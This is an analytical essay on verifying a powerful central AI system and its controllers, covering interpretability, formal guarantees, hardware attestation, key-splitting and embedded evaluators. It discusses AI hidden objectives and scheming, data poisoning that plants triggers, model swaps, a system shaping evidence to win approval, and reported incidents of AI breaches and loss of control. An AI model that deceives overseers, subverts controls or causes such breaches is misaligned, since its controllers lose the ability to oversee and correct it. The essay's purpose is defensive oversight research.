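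A second tool might help a great deal. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent, two clean results would reduce the doubt from 0.6% to about 0.03%. If it missed exactly the same models, the doubt would not change. Tools that all read the same activations, and that researchers have checked on the same few planted examples, probably make some of the same mistakes. A behavioural test is more likely to make different ones, so behavioural testing remains useful even when it is not conclusive on its own.

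Any result also applies only to the weights the auditors examined. If the system keeps learning after the audit, or its controllers retrain it, the evidence gradually stops applying to the system in use. A central system would therefore need repeated audits, and it would have to cooperate with them after it had gained decisive power.

### What Amodei and Nanda expect

Amodei and Nanda disagree about how far interpretability can go. Amodei traces many of the risks of AI to our inability to see what a model is computing. Developers therefore cannot rule out that a model is deceiving them, and they have no firm evidence to persuade those who doubt the danger. He compares asking a model whether it is deceptive to asking people whether they are terrorists, which is plainly unreliable even if how they answer may reveal something. In 2025 he bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable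 way of diagnosing even very advanced AI within five to ten years. Anthropic's nearer goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

Nanda once hoped for something similar. By July 2025 he had concluded that the field would probably not achieve its most ambitious goal, because companies would deploy human-level or superhuman AI before anyone could understand it deeply and reliably. He told Wiblin that people should not expect that kind of confidence from any area of safety research. He still thinks that detecting deceptive AI with medium reliability would be very useful as one of several imperfect safeguards with different gaps.

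Wiblin sums up the hope as detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time. The protection this offers depends on which concepts the tools miss. If the misses are random, the tools will eventually detect an objective that influences the model every day, but if they always miss the same kinds of concept, an objective of that kind could stay hidden indefinitely. Layers of imperfect safeguards also offer less protection against a central system with decisive power, because they would all have to work before the system had that power.

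Barez and colleagues describe researchers who still seek a complete causal account of what a model computes, while Nanda and others favour tools that are useful without one. Some researchers try to make models easier to understand by forcing nearly all the weights to be zero during training. The circuits in these models are much smaller, and experiments confirm that the circuits produce the behaviour being studied. But the models are less capable for their size and need far more computing power to train, and researchers have struggled to keep them understandable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

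Even Amodei's goals would not meet all six requirements. A tool that detects most problems still misses some, and he does not claim that it would work on a model that had learned to evade it. He also thought it too early for governments to mandate such scans, because it was unclear what a law should require of companies. The review by Barez and colleagues gives little sign that the 2027 goal is close. It finds that current methods are hard to apply to the largest models and that their value for safety is still disputed.

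Timing may matter as much as the quality of the tools. If a reliable scan takes the full five to ten years in Amodei's bet, it would arrive around 2030 to 2035, but he thought that AI with the combined ability of a country full of geniuses could arrive in 2026 or 2027. He proposed using export controls on chips to give democracies a lead of one or two years, part of which they could spend on interpretability before going further. On his dates, that lead would cover only part of a gap of three to nine years.

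## What predictability would need to achieve

People rely on many things they cannot see inside because they can predict their behaviour well enough. Predictability might therefore make up for some of what interpretability cannot yet provide. A person might try to predict three different things about a powerful system: each action it takes, the outcome of its actions, and the limits it will not cross.

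### Moves, winners and rules

Anyone who could predict every move of a chess grandmaster could play as well as the grandmaster by making the predicted moves. Ordinary spectators can't do this, but they can predict that the grandmaster will beat a novice. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) uses such a contest to warn that if AI systems become much more intelligent than people and their aims conflict with ours, we should expect to lose.

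Predicting the winner depends on knowing what the grandmaster wants. If a gambler has bribed the grandmaster to lose, the prediction fails, and the first twenty moves may give no sign of the bribe. A hidden objective would make forecasts about a superintelligence fail in the same way.

Predictions about limits are more robust. Chess websites reject illegal moves, so a spectator can be certain that no bishop will move like a rook, no matter how strong the player is or whether the game is fixed.

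A central system would need limits of this sort before anyone could trust it. Requiring predictable actions would defeat the purpose of building a superintelligence, which is to find plans that people would not have thought of. A developer could predict a single action by giving a second copy of the system the same input. But this would not show the action's consequences, and it could not be used to predict actions far in advance because their inputs would not yet be known.

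### A harmless-looking instruction

Limits on a system that acts in the world may leave gaps, unlike the rules of chess, which cover everything that can happen on the board. Suppose an AI system controls a dam and is allowed to release between 50 and 200 cubic metres of water a second. In a dry month, it cuts the flow from 120 to 60 to save water. Nobody at the dam knows that a power station downstream draws its cooling water through a pipe that runs dry when the flow falls below 80. The station shuts down and a city loses power. The system stayed within its limits, and an engineer who checked the change in flow would probably have approved it.

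Dalrymple and colleagues distinguish rules about what a system outputs from rules about what happens as a result. The minimum flow of 50 was predictable, but it was a rule about outputs. A rule about results, such as one that no release may cut off anybody's water, would have protected the power station, but only if somebody could work out beforehand which releases would break it.

A list of forbidden results can't cover an effect that nobody has imagined, but engineers can still limit how quickly the system changes things. If the flow is allowed to fall by only 5 cubic metres a second each hour, it takes eight hours to drop from 120 to 80, and the station's staff have time to notice the falling river and phone the dam. Such a limit works even if nobody foresaw the harm, provided that the harm shows early and people can reverse it. It would be little use against a poison that takes years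 to act, or against a system that nobody could overrule.

### What no program can decide

There are mathematical limits to what anyone can predict about programs in general. In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice proved that if the answer to a question about behaviour is yes for some programs and no for others, no procedure can answer it correctly for every program. One such question is whether a program ever prints the letter X.

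Suppose a program checks the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that is not the sum of two primes, and releases poison gas if it finds one. The program is dangerous only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, which mathematicians have been trying to settle since 1742. A procedure that could determine whether any given program is dangerous would have to settle every problem of this kind.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied this reasoning to AI. They imagined a perfect harm detector, which takes any program and its input and correctly reports whether running the program on that input would harm people. They proved in four steps that no such detector can exist.

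1. Take any program *T* and any input *I*.
2. Write a new program that first runs *T* on *I* in isolation, and then does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people if *T* eventually finishes, and never does if *T* runs forever.
4. The detector could therefore tell whether any program ever finishes, which Alan Turing had already proved impossible.

Alfonseca and colleagues extend their argument from arbitrary programs to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligence must be able to run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world. They conclude that no procedure can guarantee its containment, and that people would at best have to accept a small but positive error rate when deciding whether a machine is harmful. They concede that nobody can prove that opening a smartphone app won't set off a chain of events that ends in nuclear war, though people are confident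 for practical purposes that it won't. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence.

### Programs that people choose

The theorem concerns arbitrary programs, but a builder chooses which program to build. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge made this objection in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, yet people have proved Pythagoras' theorem. Engineers could likewise design an AI system that does not run arbitrary programs. CSER adds that such a system might still be too complex to predict in practice.

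One of Alfonseca and colleagues' examples has since supported this reply. They described the puzzle of finding which very simple machine with five internal states leaves the most symbols on its tape, among those that eventually stop. Nobody had been able to prove that about 40 of the five-state machines run forever. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) established whether each of 181,385,789 machines stops. The longest run among those that stop is 47,176,870 steps, and a computer has checked the proof. But a similar result is unlikely for much larger machines. In 2021, the longest known run for a six-state machine that stops was already a number of steps with more than 36,000 digits.

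The errors that Alfonseca and colleagues consider unavoidable also need not include approving a dangerous system, because a certifier can approve only systems that come with a proof of safety and reject everything else. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that any method that certifies only safe agents must fail to certify some safe ones. That is tolerable for a decision about irreversible power, because people who reject a safe system lose its benefits but can keep looking for another.

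A proof can set limits on programs whose behaviour nobody can predict. For example, the proof of the seL4 kernel's isolation holds whatever the programs running on it do, provided the hardware works as the proof assumes. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* uses theorems by Gödel and Turing to argue that any sufficiently powerful AI will behave unpredictably. Even if that is right, some limits on the AI's actions could still hold.

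In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) propose building AI from parts and operations that already have proofs. They note that an ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of calculations for each output, so it always finishes. In principle, someone could test it on every possible input. But even a 300-bit input has about 2 × 10^90 possible values, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

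The paper's more practical suggestion is a filter, in which a judging program checks each output and replaces anything unacceptable with a harmless default, much as a chess website rejects illegal moves. The combined system then meets the judge's criteria by design. The hard part is writing the judge, which would have to detect that a flow of 60 harms a power station. An earlier version of the paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), also warns that making a system's alignment decidable does not make the system aligned.

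### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues use the term *guaranteed safe AI* for approaches that aim to give an AI system a quantitative safety guarantee. They point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better engineering theory later reduced failures to less than 0.4% a decade. Their proposal has three components.

| Component | What it must supply | In the dam example | How it could fail |
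|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world, including what is uncertain | How each release changes the river, and who draws water where | It leaves out the power station's pipe |
| Safety specification | A precise statement of which effects are acceptable | The chance that a release cuts off any user stays below one in a million a year | It protects households but forgets power stations |
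| Verifier | A proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, that others can check | A proof that the controller meets the specification in every kind of weather in the model | It finds no proof, or accepts a faulty one |

The AI system's reasoning can remain opaque if the verifier can show that the system's outputs satisfy the specification within the world model.

World models and specifications vary greatly in quality. The weakest world model that Dalrymple and colleagues list is a trained simulator that nobody can see inside. Better ones are causal models that experts have fully audited, or that have been proved consistent with the laws of physics. Specifications range from the intuitions of human judges to a complete statement of everything people might want. Engineers routinely write specifications for narrow tasks, such as keeping a robot from colliding with things. Specifying that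 a chatbot must never give harmful advice is much harder, because whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases.

A proof is only as reliable as its model and specification. If the river model omits the pipe, operators will have a flawless proof that the release is safe, and the release will cause the blackout. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) makes the same point about certificates for AI agents' actions. A certificate establishes only the formal statement someone wrote down, and people have to use governance to address the gap between that statement and what they meant.

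Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the guarantee should account for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that they have proved safe for *n* steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^*n*.

Suppose the dam's controller makes a decision every hour, or 8,760 a year. If ε is one in a million, the guarantee for a year is about 99%. If it is one in 10,000, the guarantee falls to about 42%, even though the proof is perfect. Someone also has to justify the value of ε, which is difficult if the main worry is a pipe that nobody knows about.

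They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated and dangerous plans, the world must be predictable enough for people to build good models of it. I don't think this follows. The system's own model might be too complicated for any human to audit. Also, the system would only need to be accurate about the plan it had chosen, whereas a verifier would need to be accurate about everything the system was permitted to do. Their strongest reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and using a world model at least makes them explicit.

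Human behaviour is especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing a set of things people might do, without saying how likely each is, and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. At the dam, engineers could assume that every user may draw any amount up to a legal limit. For a system that ran much of the economy, the set would be so large that the verifier might reject every useful plan.

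Good predictions aren't enough to make a world model safe either. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a review of 163 works, explains that errors can also enter through a system's observations, memory or evaluation of plans. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proposes certifying a model only for those steps from one situation to another where the agent's behaviour implies that the model is accurate. This may be useful for a delivery robot that repeats the same steps every day. But a central system's most important step would be gaining decisive power, which nobody would have seen it do before.

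### Progress in 2025 and 2026

Most of the recent progress is in narrow areas. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine teams were to develop quantitative guarantees for areas such as infrastructure, healthcare and manufacturing. One Oxford project concerns AI that coordinates electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries on the power grid, using a technique that grid operators have not adopted because it lacks safety guarantees.

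The programme changed direction in November 2025. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that frontier AI had advanced faster than expected, so the agency would broaden its mathematical tools and stop investing in specialised AI systems that would use them. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page says the first applications will probably be in cybersecurity and microelectronics.

AI has also made proofs easier to produce. In November 2026, UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, citing Ars Technica, described a four-week project in which AI agents helped prove security properties of the Signal messaging protocol. When the agents were given older versions with known flaws, they found the flaws and showed that no proof was possible until those flaws were fixed. The project covered parts of the protocol, not the whole app, and people reviewed the key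 stages.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) applies guaranteed safe AI to agents that use software tools. An agent can plan in any way, but before a request runs, it has to supply a proof that the request respects an agreed contract. The guarantee assumes that the model covers every relevant change while the request is running, including changes that others make. For example, a proof that a release from the dam is safe could be correct when it is made but no longer apply an hour later, if another dam upstream has closed its gates.

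These projects strengthen the verifier more than the other two components. Software suits the method because people wrote the rules of the environment a program runs in. Nobody has a comparable description of society, and a central superintelligence would affect almost every part of it.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) proposes an AI system that would be predictable because it had no goals. The system would only estimate how likely statements are to be true. It could predict that a criminal will lie without lying itself or wanting the lie to happen.

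The design separates facts from claims in the training data. *AI Safety* (2026), an outside account, gives the example of a company that says its product is safe. The data records that the company said so, and the Predictor must separately estimate whether the product is safe. This should make the Predictor less likely to imitate what people say, including statements that express human goals.

Developers must also never reward the Predictor for what its answers bring about. They could not train it to please users, for example, or choose between versions of it by comparing what happened after release. They can add the observed effects of a prediction to the data for a new training run, but only as ordinary evidence.

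Separate code, which people can audit, would propose actions and query the Predictor for the probability that each would cause harm. Suppose the Predictor estimates a 0.1% chance that somebody downstream will lose their water if the dam maintains its current flow, and a 5% chance if it cuts the flow. If this more than fiftyfold increase in the odds of harm exceeds a set threshold, the code blocks the change.

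The main safety result is an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

To define *R*, Bengio and colleagues group randomly initialised Predictors by how well they meet the training objective. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and *C* is the most that training could multiply this share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were a thousand, the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

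The paper argues that *R* should be tiny because a dangerous Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and that *C* should be modest because nothing in training rewards that pattern. Both arguments are plausible, but neither quantity has been measured. If *C* turned out to be a billion, the formula would guarantee nothing. The paper also states what converting raw text into facts and claims must achieve, but does not provide a finished method.

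The result covers only misalignment in the Predictor itself. It does not cover errors caused by missing data, so the Predictor could still overlook the power station's pipe. It also excludes misuse by people, deliberate manipulation of the training data, agents built on top of the Predictor, and interactions between several Predictors. The design therefore addresses only one of the three parties who might hold a central system's power, the system itself, and not its controllers or anyone who tampers with it. *AI Safety* recommends combining the design with other, partly independent controls.

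### When a verdict expires

Like an audit, even a perfect proof applies only to one version of a system, so it may not hold after retraining. The world can change too. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that human drivers might become more aggressive around self-driving cars after getting used to them, and a million safe miles would then no longer be good evidence that the cars are safe.

Limits enforced from outside last longer. If a separate program blocks every release below 80 cubic metres a second, retraining the dam's controller does not change the rule. But a more capable controller might find another way to lower the river, such as persuading a farmer upstream to divert it. The blocking program would still work, but its designers' assumptions about what the controller could do would be out of date.

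A system that learns in use may change faster than inspectors can examine it. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents, as they learn, build a simplified model that can be formally checked, so that verification can keep pace. The paper is mostly a plan for future research. Developers could also freeze the system between inspections, but it would then adapt more slowly to new conditions.

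The problem is greatest when a system helps to build its successor. A proof that the old system respects its limits does not cover the new one, unless the limits include what the old system may build. If each generation has a 99% chance of preserving the limits, they have about a 61% chance of surviving 50 generations. Melo and colleagues add that fully checking any computer takes a much larger one, whose own properties would then need checking. People could avoid this regress by requiring every successor to come with a proof that a simple, unchanging program can check, but this would protect only the properties they had managed to write down.

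*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety case for an AI coding agent at a fictional company, RobotCorp. The case expires after three months. Any update to the underlying model, such as from Gemini 2.5 to 2.6, suspends the agent's right to add code until the company has checked it again. RobotCorp can enforce this because the agent has no power over the company. A central system with decisive power would have to accept the suspension voluntarily.

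### Who has to understand the evidence

If the person who approves a system cannot follow the evidence, they are trusting whoever produced it. Barrett and colleagues worry that AI can now write safety documents that look coherent even when no human understands them. Their method, published in August 2026, asks decision-makers to show that they understand four things: the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision and its consequences, and why they face this decision instead of another. For each, the decision-maker should have five abilities, shown here with questions that might arise about the dam.

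| Ability | What the decision-maker must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explain | Put the argument into their own words | Why should no release cut off anyone's water? |
| Reason | Trace how the main claims follow from the evidence | Which measurements support the river model? |
| Predict | Say what would happen to the argument if conditions changed | What if a new factory starts drawing water? |
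| Challenge | Find plausible ways in which the argument could be wrong | Could somebody be drawing water without appearing in the records? |
| Revise | Say how the argument would have to change to support the decision | What must we learn before allowing a flow below 80? |

Decision-makers may rely on experts for some parts, but they must say where and why this is justified. They also record what they do not understand and whether the decision depends on it. Suggested tests include defending the safety argument without AI help and finding the flaw in a plausible AI-written argument.

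Four people tried the method over 12 weeks, playing the roles of experts and decision-makers. In their main scenario, RobotCorp wants an AI agent to write software for robots that work beside people. The team started from a published Google DeepMind argument that the agent's underlying model could not cause severe harm by scheming (secretly pursuing aims of its own). They found that this argument depended on oversight inside Google, which RobotCorp would not have. Its threshold for severe harm also seemed to be $1 billion, whereas RobotCorp wanted to keep losses below $10 million. The team eventually stopped asking whether to deploy the agent and asked instead whether to invest in better controls and more evidence.

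In their other trial, the team sketched how the method would apply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about the danger of superintelligence. They had no specific system to examine, so they had to rely more on theory and indirect evidence, but they could still identify which parts of the book's argument had less support.

Barrett and colleagues devised tests of decision-makers' understanding but did not try them on anyone. They also had no evidence about how well RobotCorp's proposed controls would work. The trials therefore show that the method can expose gaps in an argument, and even in its authors' grasp of it, but not that people who pass the tests make better decisions. One of the researchers had also developed the method they were assessing.

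In a large organisation, a chief executive might rely on a technical director, who relies on a head of research, who relies on safety engineers. Barrett and colleagues do not settle what would justify such a chain of reliance. With a superintelligence, the engineers might in turn rely on the system under assessment, which could shape the evidence to get itself accepted. The method allows decision-makers to conclude that they don't understand a system well enough, and Barrett and colleagues suggest that it may be useful to learn that nobody can understand an advanced system. That finding would be a good reason to withhold approval from a system whose power nobody could take back.

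## Checking the people who control a central system

Suppose the evidence proves that a central system always obeys its controllers, and decision-makers understand that evidence. The controllers would then command a workforce that is larger than any state's and never refuses an order. Ball worries about this danger, which is also a concern in work on AI-enabled coups.

To check the controllers, outsiders would have to establish four more claims:

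- The model in use is the one that inspectors examined.
- Nobody has tampered with it, during training or afterwards.
- Only people with the proper authority instruct it, and there is a record of what they ask for.
- Nobody can change the model or its permissions without the consent of several independent parties.

These claims are mostly about files, machines and signatures, which are easier to examine than a ruler's motives.

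### Fingerprints, chips and records

A program called a hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, the file's *fingerprint*. Changing a single weight in a model's file produces a completely different fingerprint, and with a good hash function, nobody knows how to construct a second file with the same fingerprint. Inspectors can publish the fingerprint of the model they examined. Anyone who later gets access to the weights can recalculate the fingerprint and compare the two.

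*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a paper on protecting AI systems from secret changes, recommends fingerprints as a defence against *model swaps*, in which someone trains a corrupted model separately and substitutes it for the real one. Developers would sign the model's fingerprint at each stage of development so that inspectors could trace the finished model back to its origins.

If somebody poisoned the training data, though, inspectors will publish an accurate fingerprint of a poisoned model. Banerjee and Aarne consider poisoned data the main method of tampering. They cite experiments in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger, whether the model had 600 million weights or 13 billion. They also describe an attack in which an AI filter failed to remove the poisoned examples even though it had a full description of the attack.

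The operators could also publish the right fingerprint while running a different model. *Hardware attestation* is meant to prevent this by having the chips themselves report what they are running.

1. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into each chip, and publishes a matching key that anyone can use to check the chip's signatures.
2. An outsider sends the chip a new random number.
3. The chip calculates the fingerprint of the weights and software it has loaded.
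4. It signs that fingerprint together with the random number.
5. The outsider checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one that the inspectors published.

The random number prevents the operators from replaying an old answer. Some chips could also run only code that both sides have approved, without revealing either side's secrets to the other. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expected simple versions of this soon, but doubted that existing chips could withstand an attack by a well-funded state. Anyone who extracted a chip's signing key could forge its answers. Attestation also doesn't cover chips the outsider doesn't know about, which might be running a second copy of the model.

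An approved model running on approved chips may still be taking instructions from the wrong person, so outsiders also need a record of those instructions. Each instruction would carry its sender's digital signature, and each entry in the record would include a cryptographic fingerprint of the entry before it. Altering an old instruction would then change every later fingerprint. If a court, a legislature and an auditor each kept a copy of the latest fingerprint, the operators could not secretly rewrite the record. They could still leave an instruction out, unless the chips were built to carry out only recorded instructions.

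The people who keep these copies must be outside the controllers' authority, because a record that the chief executive can have deleted protects only against junior staff. Banerjee and Aarne warn that senior executives can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews.

Banerjee and Aarne propose combining four defences: secure infrastructure, audits of the training data, audits of the model, and monitoring that can block harmful behaviour in use. They consider all four seriously underdeveloped. They want the American government to help, for example by having intelligence agencies test AI companies' security. This would be useful against foreign spies, but not if the government itself ran the central system.

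### Three keys out of five

Fingerprints and records help outsiders detect a change, but blocking one requires a lock. For example, the chips could accept new weights or permissions only if three of five key-holders approve. The five might be the president's office, the legislature, the supreme court, the company that built the system and an international inspectorate.

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a key like this in 1979. Treat the key as a number *s*, choose two other numbers *a* and *b* at random, and give the holder with number *x* the value

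*f*(*x*) = *s* + *ax* + *bx*².

Three points determine a curve of this kind, so any three holders can calculate *s*. If holders 1, 2 and 3 have the values 10, 15 and 22, then

*s* = 3 × 10 − 3 × 15 + 22 = 7.

Holders 1 and 2 know only that *s* is 15 less than holder 3's value, which could be anything. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic that gives two holders no information about the key. These systems can also let each holder contribute part of a signature, so nobody ever has the whole key.

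A change needs approval from any three of the five holders, and there are ten possible groups of three. Blocking a change also takes three holders, because if only two refuse, the other three can still approve it.

Now suppose a new law lets the president dismiss the company's chief executive. Two of the five key holders then answer to the president, who needs only one more to approve a change. The other three can still act against the president's wishes, but only if they all agree. The table shows how the president's position changes. The last column assumes that each holder outside the president's control has an independent 10% chance of approving an improper change.

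| Keys the president controls | Approvals required | Allies needed to make a change | Allies needed to block one | Chance that an improper change succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Three of five | Two of the other four | Two of the other four | 5% |
| Two | Three of five | One of the other three | One of the other three | 27% |
| Two | Four of five | Two of the other three | None | 3% |
| Three | Three of five | None | None | 100% |

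Requiring four approvals makes an improper change much harder, but it also gives the president a veto over every correction, including any needed because of the president's own abuse. One solution is to make it easier to stop the system than to change it. For instance, any two holders could pause it for three days, but extending the pause would require three holders. The rules would also have to prevent the same two holders from pausing it again every three days.

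The key-holders' independence depends on who can appoint, pay, dismiss or arrest them, and the mathematics cannot guarantee it. The lock also works only on chips designed to require it. Someone who copied the weights to other machines would not need any approvals, so the guards at the data centre would matter as much as the key-holders. Nobody could approve a billion decisions a day, so the holders would have to approve general rules and a short list of grave actions, such as using force against citizens. The record of instructions would have to cover everything else.

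### Evaluators inside the companies

AI companies have begun to let outside evaluators examine their work from within, though the evaluators can only investigate and report. In September 2026, Amodei promised to embed evaluators in Anthropic with access similar to an employee's, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, the six evaluators have offices, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the evaluators as they would with colleagues.

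OpenAI named four assessors a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the interpretability company Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training. The other two are Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme, and Transluce, a nonprofit that investigates how models behave. They have published their terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* respectively. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes further details of Apollo's agreement in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

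| Arrangement | Length | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | No end date announced | Most internal systems, but not customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Four months | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems, and approved employees | OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, and Apollo cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI or other evidence confirms it |
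| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected safety tests and many records of past runs | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can publish nothing about models that OpenAI only uses internally |

Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx says that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, which OpenAI started voluntarily, but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access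 During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that the restrictions might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

Employees may also be afraid to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. One, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the investigators of the Hugging Face attack.

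Even with unlimited access, evaluators who asked only about the models could miss abuse by the people who control them. Apollo Research plans to investigate whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' controls, whether tests can provoke this, whether it has happened inside OpenAI, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. Even if all four answers were reassuring, an executive could still be using an obedient model to gather compromising material on politicians. Embedded evaluators are still well placed to look for this kind of abuse. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on its models, and that serious risks can arise long before a model's release. An evaluator who could see who was instructing an unreleased model could also ask what they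 were using it for.

METR has shown that outsiders with enough access can correct a company's account of itself. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also concluded that Anthropic's public report understated how much the company's research was speeding up. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

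Readers cannot check most of the evidence for this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He says the details were commercially sensitive and could have helped other companies to speed up too. That concern is reasonable, but it means the public has to trust METR instead of verifying the evidence. Such heavy redaction isn't inevitable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered misalignment risks at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, says that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where explicitly noted.

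The evaluators' independence varies. METR and Transluce take no payment from the companies for these assessments. But Anthropic will pay another of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

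### The accord and the law

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners.

The White House accord of 29 September does not change this. Its signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, but the accord is voluntary. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI says its assessments support this commitment. A company could therefore keep the commitment while choosing the assessors, their questions and much of what they may publish. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* notes that nobody has settled how to fund the evaluators, how much access they should have or whom they should report to.

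Illinois has gone further with a law that requires audits, but only from 2028. A legal duty is harder to abandon than a voluntary pledge. But the audits would verify who controlled a system only if auditors had to examine the machines, instructions and permissions described above.

METR has also called for independent investigations after incidents. Investigators would read the records of what the AI did, interview employees and study whether the AI's training had encouraged its behaviour. METR is now investigating Anthropic's breaches of outside organisations in this way, following its work on the Hugging Face attack. Such investigations can find causes that a company missed, but only after the harm has happened.

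A company's own board could act sooner. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company. But Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy site, reports early signs that the nonprofit exercises less oversight than OpenAI's restructuring agreements intended and may lack the staff and access to do more. The site acknowledges that much of the relevant information is not public.

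Courts can act against the company's wishes. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. If the national government controlled the system, it might be able to ignore the courts, and the next possible check would be another country.

### Verification between states

Scher and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about superintelligence, ask how the United States and China could each check that the other was keeping an agreement on AI. They start with chips because these are easier to track than secret data centres. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to make sure nobody removed any.

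Chips could also report their own location. A signal cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that answers a server within two milliseconds must be within about 300 kilometres of it. This check doesn't require foreign inspectors to enter the building, but it works only while the chip's signing key stays secret. Someone who stole the key could put it in a different device near the server and move the chip elsewhere.

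Inspectors could then account for the time chips spend on each task. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and inspectors can confirm how the operators used 7 million of them. If a forbidden training run needed 5 million chip-hours, the unexplained 200,000 a month would take 25 months to reach that total. But if better algorithms cut the requirement to 500,000, it would take only two and a half months. Scher and Thiergart name algorithmic progress as one of the main difficulties. Another is that many small sites might join together for one large run.

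They are more optimistic about limiting the connections between chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast connections to one another but only a slow connection to the outside world. This would be enough to answer users' questions, but not to take part efficiently in a large training run spread across many sites.

Limits on training would not stop the controllers of an existing central system from abusing it, since they could do so without training anything. Other states would need to monitor every running copy, which Scher and Thiergart consider difficult. Their most promising suggestion is to use strong security to keep the weights inside one data centre and then watch that centre closely. They also recommend interviews and protection for whistleblowers, who could reveal things that no device would measure.

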